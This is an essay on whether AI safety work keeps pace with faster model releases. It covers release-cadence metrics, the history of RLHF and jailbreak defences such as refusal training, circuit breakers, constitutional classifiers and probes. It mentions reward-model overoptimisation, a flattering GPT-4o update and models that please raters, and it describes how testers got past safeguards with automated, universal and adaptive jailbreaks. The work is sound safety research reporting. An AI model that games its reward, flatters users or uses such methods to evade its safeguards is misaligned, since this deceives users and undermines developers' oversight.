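# Faster AI model releases and the safety lag: whether safety work can still catch up

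## How a safety lag is measured and how often new models now arrive

A safety lag is the time between when a new capability or failure appears in an AI model and when a working response to it arrives. There have been many such lags with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and training on human preferences became standard only afterwards. Defences against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give help it normally refuses) came after the targeted chatbots had been released to the public. Interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, has mostly dealt with models smaller and older than the ones on sale.

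Safety work can respond late to a problem and still catch up if the response arrives before the next generation of models makes the problem worse. In the early 2020s, developers had a year or more to do this. In 2026, new models arrive every few weeks, and AI helps to build them. Whether safety work can keep catching up depends on how long a response takes and how soon a clearly stronger model appears.

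### How a model reaches the public

Developers build language models in stages. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text over an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model can continue a passage but is poor at following instructions. Post-training turns it into a product. The developer trains it on example answers and on human judgements of which answers are better. The second step is called preference training and is most often done by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer also rewards the model for solving problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and programming. One base model can go through post-training many times, and the company may sell each result under a new name.

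Testing comes next, and the time allowed for it has been getting shorter. Staff and sometimes outside evaluators run benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Then the company releases the model through an app or a programming interface, or publishes its parameters for anyone to download. By then, the company's own engineers may have been using the model for weeks or months.

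A safety response can enter at any of these stages. It may be a method of training a model to refuse certain requests, or a safety classifier, which is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones. It may also be a test that exposes a previously unknown failure, or a finding about what causes a failure, as long as it addresses a risk from a particular model or capability.

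### Lag, interval and slack

Write L for the safety lag and T for the release interval, the time from one model generation to the next. A generation here means a model whose abilities clearly exceed its predecessor's; a minor update under a new name does not qualify. Two further quantities follow:

- Slack = T − L, the time left between a finished response and the next generation. It is negative when the next generation arrives first.
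- Lag in generations = L / T, the number of newer generations that arrive before the response does.

If a safety response takes six months (26 weeks) and a new model generation arrives every year, L/T is 0.5 and the slack is six months, so the response is ready halfway to the next release. If a new generation arrives every six weeks, L/T is 26/6, or about 4.3, and the slack is minus 20 weeks, so four newer generations are already out when the response is ready.

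The lag can therefore shrink in months and still grow in generations, because L/T falls only when L shrinks by a larger factor than T. Suppose safety researchers double their speed, from 26 weeks to 13, while the time between generations falls from a year to six weeks. They would then be 2.2 generations late, more than four times the half-generation lag they had when releases were yearly. To get back to half a generation, they would have to finish in three weeks.

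This arithmetic doesn't account for whether a response developed on an old model works on later ones. If it does, the damage is limited to the models that went without it, but if it fails on newer models, even a short lag overstates how well safety work is keeping up. L also depends on whether it is counted from when the capability first emerges inside the company, when the public gets access, or when somebody notices the problem, and these moments can be months apart. T depends on which releases matter to the group doing the work. For a company patching its own product, T is the time until its own next model, while for a university group that studies the best model available, it is the interval between releases across the whole industry, which is shorter.

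### Counting releases

The interval between model releases was easy to see in the early 2020s. OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, GPT-3.5 22 months later in March 2022, and GPT-4 12 months after that, in March 2023. For the years since, the table uses a list of models published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress. The list gives each model's date and a capability score. The table counts the days on which each company released at least one listed model, so several sizes launched together count once.

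| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Google | 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Meta | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Most of the rise came before 2026. At the pace so far in 2026, OpenAI and Google would each have about ten release days over the full year, no more than in 2025, and Anthropic would have about eleven, nearly double its 2025 count. The list is incomplete (it omits Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026), so the true counts are somewhat higher.

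It also stops before autumn 2026, when releases were frequent. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis wrote that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence". Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five months after Fable 5. By then, OpenAI had gone from GPT-5.6, released in July, to GPT-6 Astra.

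Other counts give very different totals. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), compiled automatically from a public release tracker, lists 223 releases by ten companies since 2018, including 21 in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025 and 55 in the first seven months of 2026. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts only flagship models and major new versions. It lists 13 from Anthropic, 11 from OpenAI and 8 from Google between the start of 2023 and June 2026. Over the last four quarters, the totals were 6, 5 and 4, or one every two to three months from each company.

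Keenable lists 63 OpenAI releases, while SwiftAlerts lists 11. Keenable's earlier starting date explains little of the gap, since only eight of its 223 releases across all companies predate 2023. Nearly all of the difference comes from what each list counts as a release. SwiftAlerts concedes that reasonable people would define a release differently, and its own definition is not always easy to follow. For example, it gives Meta a current rate of zero, although Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark for April 2026.

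### Releases and capability jumps

Many releases are further-trained versions of a model already on sale. OpenAI released three dated versions of GPT-4o between May and November 2024, which score 128.8, 129.1 and 129.4 on Epoch's index. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March, May and June 2025, with scores of 144.6, 143.0 and 145.8. Google described the June version as an upgraded preview that built on the May one. The margins of error on these scores are several points, so nobody could tell the versions of either model apart by the index alone.

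Model names are also an unreliable guide to how much is new. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one base model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, and Fable has extra safeguards. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* likewise describes the November pair as one model with two levels of restriction. Claude Opus 4.8 came 42 days after Opus 4.7, and Anthropic called the improvement "modest but tangible".

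Google's summer of 2026 is the clearest example of a release count being a misleading measure of progress. The company shipped four models in its small, cheap Flash line in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*), partly because small models take less computing power to modify, so several teams can try out changes in parallel. In the same months its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed its June date, reportedly because internal candidates did not improve enough on Flash. The newest Flash model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index. The autumn releases had more mixed results. Carbon, one of the Gemini 4 models, led that index until Fable 5.2 passed it in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, but Neon brought only a small gain.

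Counting releases can also miss jumps in capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated attacks on company networks. A later version of the same model solved one that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that notable jumps do not always need a new release. Other models reach the public late or never. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research in 2026 and learned of three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October. For a risk that arises inside the company, T depends on those dates, not on the public launch.

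One compromise is to count only models that set a new record on Epoch's index. GPT-4's record stood for 352 days. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record fell seven times in 306 days, or once every 44 days on average, close to the six-week interval in the worked example. But some of these gains were well inside the margin of error. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8. The pace is also uneven. Twenty more models joined the list between Fable 5's release and mid-August, and none set a record. Keenable, using a different index, also finds an uneven pace. Its average gap between record-setting models fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then widened to 28 by July 2026.

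### The time taken for a fixed gain

A more robust way to measure T is by how long the best models take to improve by a set amount, regardless of the number of releases. This requires a scale that lasts longer than single benchmarks do. Epoch AI points out that models reach the top of most benchmarks within one to three years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than fifty benchmarks into one scale. Epoch uses models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is relative to the others, then uses those difficulties to score every model, including models that were never tested on the same benchmark. In a related index that Epoch built for mathematics, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones.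 The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability; when ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. Epoch sets the ECI's arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and a point gained near 160 may not mean the same in practice as a point gained near 130.

Among models that answer directly, the best score rose by about 6 points a year from 2023 to early 2025. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI had earlier fitted the data with a break in April 2024 and found about 8 points a year before it and 15 after, so the recent rate depends less on the choice of method than the older one does. If the fixed gain is five points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, it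 took ten months at the old rate and takes a little over four at the new one. Five is an arbitrary choice, but using ten would double both intervals without changing their ratio.

Frequent releases could make progress look faster than it is, because a record that companies update more often tracks the true frontier more closely. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for this by drawing straight lines between successive records and judging the fit day by day, and still found an acceleration. Progress sped up on three of its four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no change. It gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, and has only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models, which may be too short a period to reveal a change in pace.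 A larger reservation is that the other three measures all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers and companies have trained hardest. Risks from other abilities, such as persuasion, may be growing more slowly.

METR's 50% time horizon, introduced by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. METR gives models more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times people on most of them. It then fits a curve of success against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 that was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this is neither how long a model can run alone nor how much of a job it can replace,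 because the tasks are tidy and the human experts start without background knowledge of them.

METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days from 2023 onwards. AISI has a similar measure for cybersecurity tasks, which requires an 80% success rate. It estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends.

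The latest readings are less reliable than the trends. Globaia, a site that charts data from METR and Epoch, puts the longest METR horizon at roughly 17 hours, in April 2026. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that the newest models cannot do. Each evaluation also takes METR at least one to two weeks, and its page showed no figure yet for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. On the Epoch index, Globaia gives 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the increase is 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. Two points are weak evidence of a new trend, especially since Epoch recalculates old scores as new models come in.

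METR's study of Anthropic provides stronger evidence of a further speed-up. On the company's own version of the index, its models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. The result relies on the unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. When METR added other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4.

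Each measure gives a different T, and so a different answer for the six-month response. The two right-hand columns show six months divided by the earlier interval and by the recent one.

| What marks the end of an interval | Earlier T | Recent T | L/T then | L/T now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any release by ten companies (Keenable) | 17 days (2023) | 4 days (January to July 2026) | 10 | 47 |
| A new record on the ECI | 352 days (after GPT-4) | 44 days (August 2025 to June 2026) | 0.5 | 4.2 |
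| Five points on the ECI | 304 days (non-reasoning models) | 130 days (reasoning models) | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| A doubling of METR's time horizon | 196 days (whole record) | 131 days (since 2023) | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Five points on Anthropic's own index | 122 days (before October 2025) | 63 days (since then) | 1.5 | 2.9 |

In every row, a response that takes a fixed amount of time now arrives more generations late than it used to, but how much later depends heavily on the measure. If each new record counts as a generation, the six-month response arrives four generations late. If a generation requires a clear gain in ability, which is closer to the definition, the response arrives between one and two generations late on public models and about three late inside Anthropic. The first row counts products, which have little to do with generations.

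Whether the pace is still rising also depends on the measure. Public data from several sources show the acceleration of 2024. Epoch's frontier then followed a straight line up to its September 2026 analysis, and OpenAI's and Google's release days had levelled off by August. The evidence for a second acceleration comes mainly from the unreleased Anthropic models, and outsiders can check little of it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in METR's report, saying the details could help others go faster.

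## Preference training after GPT-3

GPT-3, released in May 2020, wrote fluent text but often failed to do what people asked. Given an instruction in French to write a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story instructions. As a base model, it was trained to continue text, and a writing exercise could plausibly be followed by more exercises. It also made up facts and wrote toxic passages. OpenAI's main response was preference training, which caught up with model releases in January 2022, when it became the default for OpenAI's customers, 20 months after GPT-3 appeared and 14 months before GPT-4.

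### How the training works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that OpenAI developed for GPT-3. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the training had three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers. GPT-3 learned to imitate these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts.
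2. For 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score.
3. The model from step 1 answered prompts from a set of 31,000, and the reward model scored each answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then made high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody had to read the answers at this stage.

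Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine answers gives 36. The reward model assigns a score r(x, y) to each answer y to a prompt x. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch uses in its mathematics index. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions match the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

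The third step maximises r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the model after step 1. The second term penalises drift from that starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model that optimises hard enough will find answers that the reward model scores too highly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) showed this by varying β. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked more. With heavier optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

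### From Atari games to GPT-3

Preference training is older than GPT-3. In June 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) used it to train agents in Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. A reward model learned from their choices. Most of the tasks needed five hours of human time or less, even though the agents never saw the real score, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, so the method took little enough human time to be practical.

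OpenAI tried the method on language models the same year, but the models were then too weak for the results to be worth pursuing. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had more success with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They changed its writing style with 5,000 comparisons, and people preferred the new version 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries, where after 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The labellers liked this, possibly because copied sentences were easy to check for accuracy. The researchers agreed with the labellers on the best of four summaries only 46% of the time, and with one another about 60%.

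The GPT-3 team knew this work well. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, for example, co-wrote the 2017 and 2019 papers as well as the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). That paper cites the 2019 results and names learning the objective from humans as a promising direction.

Four months after GPT-3, Stiennon and colleagues fixed much of the trouble with the summaries. They trained the labellers more closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and raised the labellers' agreement with the researchers to 77%. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model with preference training to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43%.

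The gains took thousands of hours of labelling and, for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning. They also covered only one task, while GPT-3's customers sent many kinds of requests.

### What InstructGPT fixed

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes. People preferred the answers of the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (steps 1 and 3) took 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

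The comparison favoured InstructGPT because many of the raters had also supplied its training data, and the test prompts came from people using its earlier versions. Neither advantage seems to explain the result, since contractors who had no part in the training preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. But all the raters came from similar pools. The training contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

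InstructGPT's record on safety was mixed. When instructed to be respectful, it wrote about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that instruction it wrote no less, and when instructed to be toxic it wrote much more. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. It tended to accept false premises, and when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several possible reasons.

Ouyang and colleagues thought InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when the result could cause harm. During training, they had told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. InstructGPT therefore addressed models that misunderstand or ignore their users, but did little about users who mean harm. Developers later trained models to refuse harmful requests, and users then found jailbreaks to get around the refusals.

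### Two lags

InstructGPT became the default four years and seven months after the 2017 paper. This is the invention lag, the time from a method's first demonstration to its use in a product. The adoption lag, from GPT-3 to the adoption of InstructGPT in response, was 20 months.

Both figures depend on which product counts. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced the new default model on 27 January 2022. The research paper came out the same day (AIwire, 2022), and a preprint followed in March. Customers had been able to try an earlier version since January 2021, but it was trained only on demonstrations. Even the 2022 default was trained with a "similar but slightly different" method from the paper's, imitating demonstrations and highly rated model answers without reinforcement learning.

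Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, as a true RLHF model, unlike its predecessor davinci-002. ChatGPT followed two days later. Human ratings had already helped shape the January 2022 models, so that month is a fair date for preference training in the broad sense, but full RLHF reached customers only 30 months after GPT-3.

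GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 34 months after GPT-3. The table shows each lag divided by that interval and, separately, by each of two recent intervals from the previous section.

| Response to GPT-3 | Lag | L/T with GPT-4 as the next generation | L/T at 130 days (five ECI points) | L/T at six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-trained beta, January 2021 | 8 months | 0.2 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| InstructGPT as default, January 2022 | 20 months | 0.6 | 4.7 | 14.5 |
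| Full RLHF, November 2022 | 30 months | 0.9 | 7.0 | 22 |

All three responses arrived before GPT-4, though full RLHF preceded it by only four months. If GPT-3.5 counts as the next generation, the January 2022 default arrived two months before it and full RLHF eight months after. The six-week column is pessimistic, because GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by far more than one record-setting model now improves on the last. But even with 130 days between generations, a response that took 20 months would arrive almost five generations late.

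These ratios describe a method's first use. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF, so the model had preference training from its release. When a method transfers to a new model like this, the long delay occurs only once.

Independent checks of the work took longer. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training method, citing competition and safety. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) was the first open reproduction of how the 2020 summarisation results improve with model size. It appeared in March 2024, three and a half years after the original, and listed more than 20 implementation details. Other companies were using RLHF well before then, so the delay was in open verification rather than use.

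### Why it arrived in time

OpenAI began working on preference training almost three years before GPT-3. If the same 55 months of work had begun with GPT-3, it would have ended in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4. This is a crude estimate, since a stronger model would have made the early research easier, but it suggests that preference training was ready before GPT-4 because of the work done before 2020.

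Developers can still correct faults that people recognise in an answer by collecting comparisons and retraining. This works much less well for faults that raters cannot see. Stiennon and colleagues called their models' errors low-risk and easy to spot, but expected more powerful systems to make subtler ones. Training on human approval can also create faults, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

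Commercial value also helped. Customers wanted models that followed instructions, and their prompts supplied much of the training data. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a safety method that made models worse at other tasks. Their first version lowered scores on several public benchmarks, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the third step. Developers still have a commercial incentive to fix errors that annoy customers. They have less incentive to run tests that expose hidden misbehaviour, which cost money and may delay a launch.

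The third condition was that OpenAI's researchers had time to work on one generation of model. InstructGPT used GPT-3's architecture throughout, and in March 2022 Ouyang and colleagues could still count their models among the largest in existence. That condition no longer holds, because a 20-month project today would have to start on one generation and finish on another. Its value would therefore depend on whether the method transfers. Preference training did transfer to GPT-4. InstructGPT also followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, though its training data included little of either. The researchers illustrated this with examples but did not measure it.

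### Safety advance or capability advance

Preference training grew out of research on long-term safety. Christiano and colleagues wanted to give agents goals that nobody can write as a formula, and Ouyang and colleagues describe RLHF as a building block for proposals to align systems more capable than people. Supporters add that researchers need to fix simple failures before they can study hard ones. A model that cannot follow instructions is little help in finding out whether a more capable one would mislead its overseers.

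Critics in the AI safety community argue that preference training removed the main obstacle to selling language models, and that the money that followed sped up the development of more dangerous ones. They point out that ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months, and that Microsoft and Google then began to race each other. Preference training may also hide problems by teaching models to give answers that merely look good to raters.

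The two sides disagree most about how much of ChatGPT's success came from preference training. Defenders credit the free chat interface and a stronger base model, and think that training the model to imitate good dialogues would have worked almost as well. They also think somebody would soon have used RLHF anyway. Critics reply that imitation gives developers less control over what a chatbot will not say, and that earlier chatbots had failed because they lacked that control. One defender guessed that ChatGPT's release brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and one critic guessed eight to sixteen, but nobody has a way to test either guess.

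OpenAI's announcement said that the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that prompts alone rarely brought out. A small test by Scale AI fits that description. On 250 Yelp reviews, with four worked examples in the prompt, davinci-002 classified 91.6% correctly and the RLHF-trained davinci-003 87.2%. With no examples, davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate than davinci-002. The newer model was therefore easier to use, but its best accuracy was no higher. Scale AI had an interest in a good result because it sold OpenAI the human feedback, though this result is not especially flattering.

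Preference training was both a safety advance and a capability advance. A model that does what its user wants is less likely to cause harm through misunderstanding but easier to misuse, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged. Its commercial value also gave OpenAI a reason to finish the work sooner, which shortened L in the ratio L/T, while the investment that ChatGPT attracted probably shortened T.

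### Later methods

PPO is complicated to run because it needs a separate reward model and fresh answers throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), published two months after GPT-4, introduced a method that needs neither. It trains the model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. The method matched or beat PPO on summaries and short dialogues. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists further variants, including Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label for whether an answer is desirable.

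Developers also use AI for some of the judging. In 2022, Anthropic began having models compare answers against a written set of principles. As of 2026, developers use preference training alongside reinforcement learning on computer-marked problems. Simpler algorithms and AI judges make retraining each new model faster, but they don't correct faults the judge fails to detect.

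## Jailbreak defences that followed deployment

InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions, so OpenAI next trained its models to refuse them. ChatGPT, launched on 30 November 2022, had this training from the start, but within days users were sharing prompts that got it to answer anyway. Since then, attackers have kept finding new jailbreaks and developers have kept responding to them. Developers can now patch a particular jailbreak in weeks, but each new kind of defence has taken them ten months or more.

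The most serious jailbreaks are universal ones, which work on most harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons. A one-off jailbreak is less serious because a person without training would need many detailed and reliable answers to make such a weapon.

### Refusal training and automated attacks

Refusal training is preference training in which the better answer to a harmful request is a refusal. It depends on the model recognising the request as harmful, and jailbreaks exploit the cases where it doesn't. OpenAI used what it learned from ChatGPT's first months to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content, but users jailbroke it within days too.

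In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere released a program that produced jailbreaks automatically. Jailbreaks it found on open models often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard too. Patching them one at a time was no longer enough, since anyone could generate more.

Some of the same researchers proposed a response in June 2024, ten months later. Their method, circuit breakers, acts on the model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Training pushes the patterns that normally lead to harmful text towards ones that lead to gibberish, so in principle the method works however a request is worded. It stopped most of the automated attacks in their tests, but by late August, human testers working with Scale AI had got past it on most of the harmful requests they tried.

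### How a classifier defence works

A safety classifier works alongside the main model and leaves it unchanged. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the version that Anthropic developed:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals.
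2. A language model with no refusal training writes example requests and answers for every item on both lists. Software then rewords and translates the examples, and adds known and newly generated jailbreaks.
3. The researchers train two classifiers on these examples. The input classifier checks the user's request. The output classifier checks the answer while the main model is still writing it. After each word or word fragment, it estimates the chance that the full answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

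A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless questions. If a new threat appears, staff can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants had to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six with detail similar to the unprotected model's.

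The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more permissive version. In automated tests, this version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on Claude's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power. The defence looks practical on these figures, but people spent the thousands of hours of attacks on the stricter prototype.

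A public challenge in February 2025 was a harder test of the more permissive approach. For a week, anyone could try to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got the model to answer all eight, one with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic put classifiers into regular use with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 29 months after the first ChatGPT jailbreaks. The lag was shorter for weapons, because the models of 2022 could give little help to anyone trying to build one. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first wrote workable protocols for dangerous biology experiments in late 2024, about six months before the classifiers were in regular use.

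### The second version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first attacked the older system again. Over 695,000 queries, testers found 13 serious weaknesses. Four of these were universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours to find. Part of the trouble was that the output classifier judged answers without the questions, so some harmful answers looked harmless.

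The replacement, an exchange classifier, evaluates the question and answer together. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries. At the earlier rate they would have found about four, so the difference could be chance. One of the two was a universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older system.

Cunningham and colleagues then cut the cost in two ways. First, they had a small classifier check all traffic and pass only the suspicious part, about 10%, to a larger one. Testers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries to this version. The rate was the same as before, but the larger sample makes it less likely that the low rate was due to luck.

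Second, they added a probe, a very simple classifier that works on the main model's internal activations. At each position t in the text, it computes σ(w·ψₜ + b), where ψₜ is those activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the reward model. The main model has to compute ψₜ anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Averaging the scores over neighbouring positions during training keeps the probe from flagging a harmless answer because of one odd word.

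The final system uses less than a fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier, or roughly 1% extra computing if we start from the older system's 23.7%. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours. These results are encouraging, but the two-stage version gives reason for caution. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for that version either, yet experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

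Jailbreaks that get past a classifier can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older system, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. Because the loss varied so much, they expect attackers to find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

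### How long experts need

AISI measures the strength of a defence by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, it had found one in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Its best-known comparison is between two unnamed models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. The experts needed 10 minutes for the first model, because a publicly known jailbreak still worked on it. The second required a new attack and took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

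Two models are too few for a trend, and both figures are for biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gave jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI also found almost no link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, meaning ability accounts for about a tenth of the variation). Resistance depended mostly on how much work the company had put into its safeguards.

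The 2026 results are mostly about hacking, where AISI's experts still needed hours or days:

| Test | Kind of misuse | Expert time to a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| First unnamed model, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Second unnamed model, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| OpenAI's newest chatbot, spring 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking | A few hours for single answers, about two days for multi-step actions |
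| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Hacking | Often within hours |

The spring figure comes from The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, and the Fable 5 figures come from SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. AISI did not get Fable 5 to complete a long attack from start to finish. It warned that the times were not comparable with those from its other tests, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods.

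OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, and that they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. But AISI had help that a real attacker would lack. It could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

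A defence can do well against known attacks and still fail against an attacker who studies it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, and got past most of them. The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks to test both models on 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks, and most successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts.

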